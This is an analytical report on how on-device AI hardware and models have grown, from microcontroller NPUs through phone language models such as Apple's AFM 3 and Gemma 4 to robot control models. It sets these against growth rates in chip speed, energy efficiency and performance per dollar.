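STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 combines an Arm Cortex-M55 processor with a neural processing unit (NPU) that peaks at 600 billion operations per second (0.6 TOPS), and has 4.2 MB of working memory. It runs the full MobileNetV2, which was too large for the STM32F746, with the weights stored in an external flash chip. According to STMicroelectronics, it processes each image in 23 milliseconds and uses 6 millijoules. The STM32H7A3, which has no NPU, takes 132 milliseconds and uses 19 millijoules to run a reduced MobileNetV2 with about an eighth of the weights and a smaller input image.

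As with larger chips, the peak figure is a poor guide to delivered speed. MobileNetV2 takes about 0.6 billion operations per picture, and the STM32N6 at its fastest setting processes a picture in 20.7 milliseconds. That is 29 billion operations per second, or 5% of the peak. The chip and its external memory also draw about 260 milliwatts while running the network, five times the 50 milliwatts that MLCommons gives as the usual ceiling for tiny devices. A battery-powered camera would have to leave the NPU idle most of the time.

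Fanariotis and colleagues ran the same networks on the Alif Ensemble E7 chip with and without its NPU. They subtracted the chip's idle energy use.

| Network | Size | Time without NPU | Time with NPU | Energy without NPU | Energy with NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 22 KB | 3.2 ms | 5.2 ms | 0.14 mJ | 0.21 mJ |
| MiniResNet | 142 KB | 47 ms | 5.1 ms | 2.6 mJ | 0.21 mJ |
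| MobileNetV2, reduced | 712 KB | 320 ms | 8.0 ms | 21 mJ | 0.40 mJ |
| TinyYolo (object detection) | 9.7 MB | 10,589 ms | 84 ms | 690 mJ | 5.0 mJ |

Larger networks speed up more, from 9 times as fast for MiniResNet to 127 times for TinyYolo. TinyYolo, an object detector, used to take more than ten seconds per picture and can now process 12 a second, fast enough for tasks such as counting people.

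MNIST ran more slowly with the NPU, but the test program may be part of the reason. MNIST and MiniResNet both took about 739,000 NPU clock cycles in total, although the NPU was busy for only 5% of them with MNIST and 50% with MiniResNet. The program probably waited for a fixed interval, since two networks with such different workloads would be unlikely to take the same time otherwise.

Fanariotis and colleagues also present SSD-MobileNet, another object detector, as a network that only the NPU could run. It failed on the processor because the software lacked one operation, which an update could have added. Memory is a firmer limit that an NPU does not remove. TinyYolo, for example, needs 1.9 MB of working memory with or without one.

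### What has grown and what has not

Microcontrollers ran simpler models before they ran deep networks. Somvanshi and colleagues describe early systems that used linear classifiers and decision trees. Engineers had to choose by hand which features of a sound or picture to measure for these models. Smaller network designs and 8-bit numbers then made deep networks practical.

The memory of ordinary microcontrollers has changed little since then. MLCommons's 2021 reference chip has 640 KB of working memory and 2 MB of flash, and the newer STM32U5 has 786 KB and 2 MB. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) gives the memory footprint of typical systems as 64 to 256 KB.

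Networks that fit in the same amount of memory have become more accurate. In 2020, MCUNet reached 61.8% accuracy on ImageNet with 320 KB of working memory, above the 56.5% that AlexNet achieved in 2012. MCUFormer exceeded 70% in 2023 with the same amount of working memory.

Many sensor tasks don't need a larger network, because the input is small and there are only a few possible answers. One ST network recognizes eight hand postures from a distance sensor. On the STM32U5, it occupies 24 KB of flash and runs in 0.67 milliseconds, using 17 microjoules. The chip has more than 80 times as much flash, so memory doesn't limit the network's size.

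A small network is also enough when it only has to decide whether something deserves attention. Sending data by radio often takes much more energy than computation, so a sensor that transmits only unusual vibrations saves power even if some of its alarms are false. A larger network would avoid some of those false alarms, but it would use more energy on every input, including the great majority in which nothing happens. When chips become more efficient, the sensor's maker may prefer longer battery life to a larger network.

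The MLPerf Tiny results can't show how common this choice is, because MLCommons deliberately keeps the benchmark's networks fixed. Those networks would be the same even if the ones in real products had grown tenfold.

#### The case for larger networks

In an article promoting its newer NDP250 chip (listed in Syntiant's *Company News and Information*), Syntiant argues that AI on devices "cannot be tiny anymore". ST, which sells chips with and without NPUs, recommends ordinary microcontrollers for vibration, current and environmental sensors, and NPUs for vision and advanced signal processing.

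Object detection results support the case for using NPUs in vision. On seven boards without NPUs, the most accurate detectors that Le and colleagues list took between 1.3 and 12.8 seconds per image. The STM32N6, which has an NPU, runs YOLOv8n, a 2.9 MB network for finding people, 28 times a second. MLPerf Tiny has no test for object detection, so buyers must rely mostly on manufacturers' figures.

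Medical signals are a harder case for tiny networks. In *Towards Real-Time ECG and EMG Modeling on μNPUs*, Millar, Thangarajan and colleagues (2026) present PhysioLite, a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms and recognizes hand gestures from muscle signals. They trained it to imitate models with 5 million and 15 million parameters, but it has fewer than 0.3 million. It takes up about 370 KB, so it fits in the 442 KB of weight memory on the MAX78000, a microcontroller with an NPU. PhysioLite came close to the larger models on heart signals, matched or exceeded earlier models on muscle signals, and responded in around 20 milliseconds or less.

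PhysioLite is several times the size of the keyword-spotting network. To make it, Millar and colleagues had to redesign the original model as well as shrink it. The larger models use attention, which multiplies parts of the input by one another, while NPUs of this size can only multiply inputs by fixed weights. Millar and colleagues replaced attention with convolutions and had the main processor supply information about timing. They don't expect microcontroller NPUs to support attention for some time, although Arm has added more general matrix multiplication to a larger NPU, the Ethos-U85. The same limitation applies to language models, and those with billions of parameters also need gigabytes of memory.

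## Models on phones and robots

Phones have the gigabytes of memory that language models need. In the late 2010s they ran image networks of a few million parameters, and since 2024 flagship phones have run language models about 700 times as large. The number of parameters a phone uses for each token has hardly changed since then, but the number it stores has begun to rise because Apple and Google now leave part of the model in flash storage.

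### From image networks to language models

MobileNet, an image classifier Google released in 2017, has 4.2 million parameters, which take up 4.2 MB at 8 bits each. Apple's first language model for phones had about 3 billion parameters, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). Computation per use grew even more. MobileNet needs 1.14 billion operations to classify a picture, while a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 1.8 trillion, or 1,600 times as many, to write 300 tokens.

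The increase in parameters averages 2.6× a year over seven years, but the growth was not steady. The two networks do different jobs, and most of the increase came when phone makers added language models. Patel and Singh attribute that step more to small models becoming good enough to be useful than to better chips. They list several such models from the same period, including Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion. By 2026, flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run models of up to about 4 billion parameters at 4 bits.

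Small models are still in use. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a security study, found 463 model files in Apple's CoreML format on a single test device running iOS 26.1. Some of Apple's CoreML files contain very simple models, such as sets of decision trees.

### Apple's 3-billion-parameter model

Apple has kept its standard phone model at about 3 billion parameters for three generations (2024, 2025 and 2026), but has changed how the phone stores and runs them. Apple (2025) compressed the second generation to 2 bits per weight, so 3 billion parameters take about 0.75 GB, plus a little more because one table uses 4 bits. The last three-eighths of the layers also reuse the cache of an earlier layer, which makes the cache 37.5% smaller.

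Apple has published differing figures for the effect of 2-bit weights on quality. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 67.8 to 64.4. Apple's announcement reported a 1.5% improvement on MMLU and a 4.6% loss on a mathematics test. The announcement's figures were measured with small add-on networks that Apple trained to recover lost quality, which may explain the difference.

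The third generation, AFM 3 Core, is better at the same size. Apple's own graders preferred its answers on 45.6% of text prompts and its predecessor's on 23.3%, and had no preference on the rest.

### How a phone runs a 20-billion-parameter model

In June 2026 Apple announced a second phone model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion parameters. It uses 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. It is a mixture of experts, but it selects its experts much less often than usual:

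1. The phone keeps the full model in flash storage.
2. When a prompt arrives, a small network reads it and selects a set of experts.
3. The phone copies those experts into working memory, where they join shared experts that the model uses for every request.
4. Together they form an ordinary dense model, which generates the answer token by token.
5. During a long answer, the model periodically selects again and replaces some of the experts.

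Apple fixes the number of active parameters in advance for each use. Speech features, for example, use 1 billion.

Flash is too slow to supply new experts for every token. Suppose that a phone reads 3 GB/s from flash and 60 GB/s from working memory, and that the model has 4 billion active parameters at 4 bits each, or 2 GB. If half of those parameters belong to selected experts, copying them from flash takes a third of a second. Doing so for every token would limit the model to 3 tokens per second. If the phone copies them only once, it can then generate up to 30 tokens per second from working memory. The copying adds about 3% to the time needed to generate a 300-token answer.

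The table shows the saving in working memory at an assumed 4 bits per parameter.

| Parameters in working memory | Memory | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 billion | 10 GB | – |
| 4 billion | 2 GB | 8 GB |
| 1 billion | 0.5 GB | 9.5 GB |

Loading the full model at 4 bits per weight would take 10 GB of memory, leaving a 12 GB phone only 2 GB for its operating system and every app. Loading only part of the model saves memory but not storage, since the full model still takes up 10 GB of flash. At 2 bits per weight, as in Apple's 2025 model, it would need half as much memory and storage.

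#### Evidence for selecting once per prompt

Apple built the model on a method that Hou, Chen and colleagues described in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025). They trained a 302-million-parameter network to score every row and column in a larger model's feed-forward layers based on the prompt. The larger model uses only the highest-scoring ones. In the first stage of training, the small network learned to choose parameters for each passage of text based on the passage before it.

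Hou and colleagues reduced models with 6, 9 and 12 billion parameters to 3 billion active parameters. The version cut from 9 billion scored about 8 points higher on coding and 5 on mathematics than a dense 3-billion-parameter model, and its scores were close to those of the full 9-billion-parameter model. If anything, the comparison favored the dense model, which had trained on 9 trillion tokens while the others had trained on 5 trillion. Selecting and loading the parameters took less than 0.1 seconds per prompt.

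It is unclear from these results how much Apple's phone model, Core Advanced, gains from its extra parameters. Hou and colleagues stored two to four times as many parameters as they used, while Core Advanced stores 5 to 20 times as many. Apple's published comparisons are with older speech systems. Core Advanced's voices scored 4.15 on a five-point scale, up from 3.87, and graders preferred its dictation by 44.7% to 17.6%. Those gains could come partly from replacing a specialized system with a language model. Comparing Core Advanced with the 3-billion-parameter Core on the same text prompts would better show the effect of the extra parameters.

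### Gemma 4 and "effective" parameters

Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family includes two models for phones, E2B and E4B, which use flash storage in another way. The E stands for "effective". Google DeepMind says E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters out of 5.1 billion in total, and E4B has 4.5 billion out of 8 billion.

Most of the difference consists of lookup tables. A language model normally starts by looking up each token in a table that gives a list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. The small Gemma models have an additional table of this kind for every layer. In E2B the vocabulary has 262,144 entries, each entry has 256 numbers per layer, and there are 35 layers, as *Gemma 4* (2026) sets out:

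262,144 × 256 × 35 ≈ 2.35 billion parameters

For each token, the model uses only that token's entry in each table, or 256 × 35 = 8,960 numbers. At 4 bits each, they take about 4.5 KB. The tables can therefore stay in flash, and the operating system uses memory mapping to load the parts that the model reads.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 1.87 billion parameters in E2B's layers and 0.40 billion in its ordinary token table, which add up to the 2.3 billion effective parameters. The effective count leaves out 2.34 billion parameters in the per-layer tables and 0.46 billion in separate image and sound networks that the phone can load only when it needs them. For text, the effective count is close to the number of active parameters, so E2B needs about 4.6 billion operations per token.

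The family's mixture-of-experts model, 26B-A4B, uses only 3.8 billion parameters per token, but Google advises loading all 26 billion into memory. At 4 bits per parameter, they take 14 to 16 GB, which is more memory than most phones have.

#### Measured memory and speed

Google stores the phone versions in a mixture of 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The weights that must be in working memory for text take 0.8 GB for E2B and 2.3 GB for E4B. The running program needs more. Google's *Gemma 4* lists peak memory and speed for a test with 1,024 tokens of input and 256 of output:

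| Model | Device and processor | Peak memory | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Galaxy S26 Ultra, general-purpose | 1.73 GB | 557 | 47 |
| E2B | iPhone 17 Pro, graphics | 1.45 GB | 2,878 | 56 |
| E2B | Raspberry Pi 5, general-purpose | 1.55 GB | 133 | 8 |
| E4B | Galaxy S26 Ultra, general-purpose | 3.28 GB | 195 | 18 |
| E4B | iPhone 17 Pro, graphics | 3.38 GB | 1,189 | 25 |
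| E4B | Raspberry Pi 5, general-purpose | 3.07 GB | 51 | 3 |

Google also lists lower memory figures that could mislead a buyer. When E2B runs on the S26 Ultra's graphics processor, its listed peak is 676 MB, less than its 0.8 GB of weights. *gemma 4 E2B it litert lm* labels that figure as CPU memory, so it probably omits weights that the graphics processor holds. Safer planning estimates are about 1.5 to 1.7 GB for E2B and 3.1 to 3.4 GB for E4B.

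Long texts add little to these totals. At 32,000 tokens, the cache takes 0.05 GB for E2B and 0.14 GB for E4B, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 of 2024 would need about 4.3 GB at 16 bits. The Gemma models store the cache in 8 bits, share it between layers and limit most layers to the latest 512 tokens.

Memory bandwidth still limits how fast these models generate text. On the S26 Ultra's graphics processor, E2B generates 52 tokens per second. At 0.8 GB of weights per token, that requires reading 0.8 × 52 ≈ 42 GB/s, about half the nominal bandwidth of a flagship phone chip. To get more tokens from each reading of the weights, Google offers a much smaller network, with 76 million parameters for E2B, that predicts the next few tokens. The main model then checks them all in one pass, and each correct prediction saves a pass. Google reports speedups of up to 2.2 times on phone graphics processors.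 On a general-purpose processor, the method can make E2B slightly slower with free-form text.

Google has also adapted the two models for Gemini Nano 4, the version built into Android. Nano 4 Fast derives from E2B and Nano 4 Full from E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year*. McCullough (2026) reports in *Gemma 4* that the new version runs up to four times as fast as the previous one and uses up to 60% less battery. The previous version has the same architecture as Gemma 3n (Google, 2025), which also came in E2B and E4B sizes, so the improvement did not depend on a change in nominal size.

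### Growth in stored and active parameters

Stored and active parameters have to be measured separately, because they now grow at different rates. Each rate below comes from only two models.

| Comparison | Period | Stored parameters, growth per year | Active parameters, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet to Apple's first language model | 2017–2024 | ×2.6 | ×2.6 |
| Apple's standard model | 2024–2026 | ×1.0 | ×1.0 |
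| Apple's largest phone model | 2024–2026 | ×2.6 | ×1.15 at most |

The last row compares a 2024 model with 3 billion parameters to a 2026 model that stores 20 billion and uses up to 4 billion at a time. Features that use only 1 billion use a third as many as the 2024 model. Apple also rounds its figures, so a 10% change in the standard model's size might not show up in them.

The number of active parameters has stayed nearly constant because memory bandwidth limits how many a phone can read for each token. An extra parameter stored in flash takes up space and adds some loading time, but the phone doesn't have to read it for every token.

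The growth in stored parameters came in a single step and would be hard to sustain. If it continued at 2.6× a year, a phone model would have about 2.4 trillion parameters in 2031 and take up 1.2 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, more than the storage of most current phones. It would be reasonable to expect stored parameters to keep growing faster than active ones, but there are too few figures so far to estimate by how much.

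### Phones without enough memory

Many recent phones cannot run the newest models. Core Advanced requires 12 GB of working memory. According to MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026), the only iPhones that could run it as of September 2026 were the iPhone 17 Pro, iPhone 17 Pro Max and iPhone Air. The standard iPhone 17 has 8 GB, as TechSpot notes, so it runs only the 3-billion-parameter Core. iPhones that don't support Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, cannot run either model.

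The same 12 GB minimum applies to iPads and Macs. *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee's reply to a developer, adds that iPads need an M4 chip or later and Macs an M3 or later. All supported devices previously used the same model, but developers now have to plan for two.

Google requires at least 12 GB of RAM for Gemini Intelligence, its package of advanced Android features. That rules out most entry-level and mid-range phones, including Google's own A-series, which has 8 GB, according to heise's *Gemini Intelligence with high hardware requirements for smartphones*. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google listed only seven phones with Gemini Nano 4: four Pixel 11 models and three Samsung foldables. Earlier versions of Nano had reached more than 140 million devices by April.

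The weights account for only part of the 12 GB minimum. The active part of Core Advanced would take at most 2 GB at 4 bits, and E2B runs in less than 2 GB. But the phone also needs memory for its operating system, the cache and open apps, and it would have to close some of those apps to make room. Both companies also require recent chips. App developers can still include the open-weight E2B in apps for phones that Google doesn't list for Nano 4, but it requires a 2.6 GB download and uses memory that the operating system may reclaim. The 2026 memory shortage makes adding memory to phones more expensive.

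### Models that control robots

A robot has to produce actions at a steady rate, and a language model that writes them as text is usually too slow. Google offers Gemma 4 for robotics on boards such as Qualcomm's Dragonwing IQ8, where the E2B version generates 31 tokens per second, according to Google's *Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4* (2026). If a robot arm needs seven numbers for each movement and the model generates one token per number, the arm can make about four movements per second on the IQ8 and about one on a Raspberry Pi 5, not counting the time to process camera images.

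OpenVLA, a robot model that university researchers and their partners released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters. It produces about six actions per second on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that few robots could carry. Google's RT-2, from 2023, had up to 55 billion parameters. It ran in a data center and sent the robot one to three actions per second over a network.

Newer designs avoid generating actions one token at a time. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) generates up to 50 actions at once, so the robot can carry out the first of them while the model computes the next group. Helix (2025), a system from the humanoid robot maker Figure, uses a large model to interpret the scene and the instruction, and a small one to move the body. Nvidia's GR00T N1 (2025) has a similar division.

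| Model | Year | Parameters | Rate | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 2024 | 7 billion | About 6 actions per second | Desktop graphics card |
| π0 | 2024 | 3.3 billion | Up to 50 actions per second, planned in groups | Desktop graphics card |
| GR00T N1 | 2025 | 2.2 billion | 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds | Data-center graphics card |
| Helix, large model | 2025 | 7 billion | 7–9 updates per second | On board |
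| Helix, small model | 2025 | 80 million | 200 actions per second | On board |

Only Helix's figures describe a system running on the robot itself. The other figures show how large the models are, but a robot's own computer may run those models more slowly.

Memory bandwidth explains why Helix splits its work between a large model and a small one. At an assumed 4 bits per parameter, the large model takes up 3.5 GB, and reading it eight times a second requires 28 GB/s. The small model takes up 80 MB at 8 bits, and reading it 200 times a second requires 16 GB/s. Together they require 44 GB/s, and current accelerators for cars and robots provide 68 to 200 GB/s. Running the large model 200 times a second would require 700 GB/s.

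Robot models have also grown mainly because their design changed. Google's RT-1 of 2022 had 35 million parameters, less than a sixtieth as many as GR00T N1. The later models in the table start from networks already trained on images and text, which have billions of parameters before any robot training. Helix's small model, which has to meet the tightest deadline, is only about twice the size of RT-1.

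## How fast processors improve

A phone or a robot has a fixed power budget, so a new chip helps it mainly by doing more computation per watt. On that measure, data-center chips have improved by roughly 25% to 40% a year over the long run, and Nvidia's modules for robots by about 20%. The modules' advertised speed has risen faster, by 81% a year, because the newer ones draw more power and Nvidia quotes their speed for lower-precision arithmetic.

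### Speed of data-center chips

The 16-bit speed of AI chips rose 36% a year, according to *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024). The data come from Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* database, which now covers more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found nearly the same rate for 32-bit speed across 45 chips from 2010 to 2023.

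In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 102 Nvidia data-center chips from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit speed rose 62% a year across all the chips and 69% a year among each year's top chips.

The studies differ mainly in how they treat changes in chip design. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speed for the earlier ones. From 2017 they use the speed of tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together, 16-bit circuits and tensor cores raised speed about tenfold. Spread over 18 years, that equals growth of about 14% a year, enough to explain more than half of the gap. Epoch AI's samples also include desktop cards and chips from other companies.

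The higher rate describes past improvement, but the lower one is a better guide to the next generation of chips unless another jump like the one from tensor cores is coming. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives growth of 60% a year since 2015, a period that also includes the arrival of tensor cores.

### Energy efficiency

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, measured the speed of leading chips per watt. Epoch AI's 2026 overview repeats the 40% figure but adds that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which would be 29% a year. In the overview's example, Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year.

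Data on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, support the higher figure. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that peak speed per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025. But they use the newest chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. At 16 bits the gain is about 15-fold, or 40% a year. Speed per watt rose unevenly, by only 6% between the 2021 and 2023 chips and then 2.8-fold over the next two years.

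Nvidia's latest chips have improved less at a fixed number format. The B300 of 2025 does 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which implies about 2,250 trillion at 16 bits, compared with 990 trillion for the H100 of 2022. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's power at 1,100 watts, while *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) lists 1,400. Depending on which is right, 16-bit speed per watt rose by 46% or 15% in three years (13% or 5% a year). Nvidia put more of its effort into 4-bit arithmetic, where the B300 does 14,000 trillion operations per second.

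All of these figures divide peak speed by rated power, so they don't show efficiency in use.

### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter up to the end of 2025, it divides the combined speed of the chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The sample covers 24 chips, and the best-selling ones count most. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 30% a year.

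Performance per dollar also grew unevenly, rising only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with only one such transition are little evidence of a trend. A longer comparison, though of only two chips, also gives 49% a year, with Nvidia's GB300 offering 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016.

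Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score. This removes most, but not all, of the effect of lower precision. The B300 is 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its score is about 55% higher at 4 bits.

Performance per dollar also depends on the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and Nvidia's at their selling price.

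| Quantity | Chips | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed | 45 AI accelerators | 2010–2023 | 35% (31–39%) | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed | Epoch AI's database | Up to 2024 | 36% | Rahman |
| 16-bit speed | 102 Nvidia data-center chips | 2007–2025 | 62% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 16-bit speed | Five generations of TPU | 2017–2025 | 63% | Jouppi and colleagues |
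| 32-bit speed per watt | 43 AI accelerators | 2010–2023 | 26% (23–29%) | Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed per watt | Leading chips | Up to 2024 | 40% | Rahman |
| 16-bit speed per watt | Nvidia's top chip each year | 2007–2025 | 55% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| 16-bit speed per watt | Five generations of TPU | 2017–2025 | 40% | Jouppi and colleagues |
| Performance per dollar | 24 chips, weighted by sales | 2023–2025 | 49% (36–66%) | Epoch AI |
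| 16-bit speed per dollar, before inflation | Nvidia data-center chips | 2007–2025 | 41% | Del Sozzo and colleagues |

### Where the gains came from

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic circuits into the same area. Shrinking transistors once also cut their power use in proportion, a relationship known as Dennard scaling, but this no longer holds. On-chip memory circuits have shrunk more slowly than arithmetic circuits. In Google's TPUs, the amount of on-chip memory grew fourfold in eight years, while 16-bit speed grew 50-fold. Chip makers can still expect gains from smaller transistors, though less than in the past. Design can matter as much as transistor size. According to the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, a Groq chip made with an older 12-nanometer process often outperforms rivals with smaller features.

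Chips have also become larger. Nvidia's chips were approaching the largest area that chip-making equipment can print in one exposure, so its Blackwell generation joins two pieces of silicon into one processor. Google's newest TPU does the same. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) lists joined and stacked chips among the main advances of the next two to five years. Companies can join more pieces, but each one adds to the processor's cost and power use.

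Specialized matrix circuits gave processors a large speedup, most of which has already been realized. An ordinary core in an Nvidia chip does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor core, Nvidia's matrix circuit, did 64 of each per cycle by multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers and adding a third. Chip makers can still enlarge these circuits, but they can't repeat the gain from first adding them. In 2017, AMD's best data-center chip had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's. AMD added matrix circuits in 2020, and by 2025 its best chip was 12% faster than Nvidia's.

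Speed gains from lower precision are also close to their limit. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles speed. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that, compared with 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, chips using tensor cores were on average 8 times as fast at 16 bits, 13 times at 8 bits and 18 times at 4 bits. AI chips have gone from 32 bits to 4 in about a decade. Two more halvings would leave a single bit, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

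"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, counts these changes of format as ordinary progress. It compares the 16-bit speed of older chips with the 4-bit speed of newer ones, so it shows nearly double the growth that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

Sparsity, the presence of many zeros in a network's numbers, can double peak speed again. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero. Networks without that pattern get no benefit. Counting sparsity adds about 10 percentage points to the growth rate for Nvidia's data-center chips.

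The rest of the gain came from higher power. Google's TPU v5p has the same number and size of matrix circuits as the TPU v4 but runs 67% faster. Its power rose by more than half, so speed per watt improved by only 6%. Nvidia's top chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and about 1,100 in 2025. Data centers can handle such increases with liquid cooling and larger power supplies, but battery-powered products can't.

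### Nvidia's modules for robots

Nvidia's Jetson modules are small computers for robots and other machines. The last three generations of the top module are AGX Xavier (2018), AGX Orin (2022) and Thor (August 2025). Connect Tech lists Xavier at 32 trillion operations per second (TOPS) and Orin at 275. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, gives 2,070 TOPS for Thor, about 65 times the figure for Xavier about seven years earlier.

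The three headline figures count different things. Xavier's is for 8-bit numbers without sparsity, which its generation of chips did not support. Orin's is for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, and Thor's is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. To compare Thor with Xavier, divide its figure by two to remove sparsity and by two again to go from 4 bits to 8:

2,070 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 ≈ 517 TOPS

Thor's specifications confirm the result. They list 517 trillion operations per second at 8 bits without sparsity, about 16 times Xavier's speed.

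| Module | Headline figure | 8-bit TOPS without sparsity | Maximum power | TOPS per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGX Xavier (2018) | 32 | 32 | 30 W | 1.1 |
| AGX Orin (2022) | 275 | About 138 | 60 W | 2.3 |
| Thor (2025) | 2,070 | 517 | 130 W | 4.0 |

Thor also draws more than four times as much power as Xavier, so the gain per watt is only 3.7-fold.

| Xavier to Thor | Total gain | Growth per year |
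|---|---|---|
| Headline figures | ×65 | 81% |
| Without sparsity | ×32 | 64% |
| Without sparsity, both at 8 bits | ×16 | 49% |
| The same, per watt | ×3.7 | 21% |

The 65-fold increase is therefore the product of three factors of similar size: 4 from number format and sparsity, 4.3 from power and 3.7 from efficiency. A network that works well with 4-bit arithmetic gets another doubling from Thor, but that step will be harder to repeat in the next generation.

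Modules with similar power limits show much the same progress. The smaller Orin NX does about 50 TOPS without sparsity at 25 watts, or 1.9 times as many per watt as Xavier. The T4000, a smaller version of Thor, does 300 at 70 watts, also about 1.9 times as many per watt as AGX Orin. If each step took three and a half to four years, performance per watt rose 17% to 20% a year.

Nvidia advertises Thor as having 7.5 times Orin's computing power and 3.5 times its energy efficiency. Both claims follow from dividing Thor's 4-bit figure by Orin's 8-bit figure. With both at 8 bits, Thor is 3.75 times as fast and 1.7 times as efficient. Nvidia's comparison table for buyers also lists the 4-bit and 8-bit figures side by side, labeled "TFLOPS (FP4—sparse)" for Thor and "TOPS" for Orin.

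#### Speed on real models

Maheshwari lists Nvidia's own tests of 11 models on the Thor and Orin modules, most of them handling up to eight requests at once. Thor was between 1.3 and 4.9 times as fast as Orin, with a median of 1.7. The smallest gain, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, matches the 1.33-fold increase in memory bandwidth. Nvidia did not report how much power the modules used, but Thor's maximum is 2.2 times Orin's, so if both drew their maximum, Thor would have done less work per watt on the median model.

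Two models with 32 billion parameters ran almost five times as fast on Thor, while one with 70 billion ran only 1.7 times as fast. Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole spread, and differences in software could account for some of it. A developer who needs a particular model to run faster has to test that model.

#### More TOPS from the same chip

Nvidia has also raised TOPS without changing the chip. The Orin Nano originally ran its graphics processor at up to 625 MHz and did 40 TOPS at 15 watts. A later "Super" mode raises the limit to 1,020 MHz and does 67 TOPS, but at 25 watts. Both modes give 2.7 TOPS per watt, so the new one helps only robots with spare power and cooling.

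#### Computers for cars

The growth rate of Nvidia's DRIVE car computers depends heavily on what one compares. A roadmap in Nvidia (2025) lists 60 TOPS for DRIVE Xavier in 2018, 254 for DRIVE Orin in 2021 and 1,000 at 8 bits for DRIVE Thor in 2024. The Xavier computer has two main chips, while Orin and Thor have one each. Another 2018 model, Pegasus, reached 320 TOPS by adding two separate graphics processors.

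Speed per main chip rose 33-fold from Xavier to Thor, or 79% a year over six years, while the speed of the whole computer rose only threefold from Pegasus to Thor, or 21% a year. These rates use the roadmap's date of 2024 for Thor, but Nvidia planned general sales of the development kit for the last quarter of 2025. Using 2025 lowers the rates to 65% and 18%. None of these rates accounts for power, which is 350 watts for the complete Thor kit.

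### Phones and the Lincoln surveys

Phone NPUs have improved about as fast as data-center chips, though there is less evidence for this. Apple rated the NPU in its iPhone chip at 5 trillion operations per second in 2018 and almost 17 trillion in 2022, a rise of about 36% a year. The rating then doubled to 35 trillion in 2023. Apple did not state the number format, and the doubling is consistent with a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

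Phone makers rarely publish how much power an NPU draws. A phone's total power budget is only a few watts, which leaves little room for the NPU's draw to grow, so much of the gain before 2023 probably came from efficiency. But the NPU's share of that budget may also have grown, so 36% is more of an upper limit than a central estimate.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's surveys cover the widest range of hardware, from chips that use less than a watt to systems that use several kilowatts. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) Update* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2023) and the survey's 2025 edition plot the peak speed of commercial products against their peak power. The 2025 edition sorts the products into very low power chips for tasks such as detecting a spoken wake word, embedded chips for cameras and small drones, chips for autonomous vehicles, data-center chips and cards, and complete data-center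 systems.

The surveys are more useful for comparing chips on sale at the same time than for measuring growth. They omit products that newer ones have surpassed or that companies no longer sell, so part of the improvement between editions comes from removing slow chips. They also usually plot each product at the number format that suits it best, either 8-bit or 16-bit, and the power figure may be for a chip, a card or a whole system.

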